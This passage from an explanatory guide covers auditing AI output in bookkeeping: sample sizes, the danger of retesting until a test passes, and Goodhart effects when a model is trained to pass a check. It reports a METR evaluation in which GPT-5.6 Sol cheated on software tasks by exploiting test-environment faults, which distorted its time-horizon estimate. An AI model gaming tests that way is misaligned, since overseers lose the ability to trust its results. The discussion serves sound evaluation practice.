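At level 1, the reviewer must record whether each row was wrong before any correction. With ten statements a month, level 2 provides about 96 audited rows a month, so promotion takes at least three months. Level 3 provides only about ten audited rows a month, too few to notice a problem soon, so a small firm may do better to stay at level 2.

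Repeating the test until it passes would weaken the rule. A task with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing one test of 300 rows, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests. The bookkeeper should therefore count every audited row since the last real change, including those from failed tests. Zhou and colleagues offer statistical tests that stay valid however often the auditor checks the results, though these are designed to detect weak subgroups rather than measure an average rate.

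### When a model learns to satisfy the check

Under *Goodhart's law*, a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. In tiered verification, a β measured on ordinary outputs may therefore no longer apply after someone trains or prompts the model to pass the check.

This can happen without intent. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which the check catches 80 and misses 20. Training on the rejected outputs removes 60 of the caught errors and none of the missed ones. The model now makes 40 errors, but β, the share that the check misses, has risen from 20% to 50%. The model has improved, but the pass rate overstates the improvement.

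Training on accepted outputs as if they were all correct is riskier, because it teaches the model its own undetected errors. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, this left a true error rate of 30%, compared with 25% when the model trained only on corrections. Repair prompts that reveal the required total can have a similar but milder effect.

A current example comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. It detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended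 almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Even the standard method depends on detection, because an attempt that nobody noticed still counts as a success. METR used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors.

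The bookkeeper can limit the problem by keeping some labelled statements and planted errors out of every prompt and training set. If she later trains the model on an audited row, she has to replace that row in the audit, because the model's result on it is no longer evidence of how well the model handles new rows.
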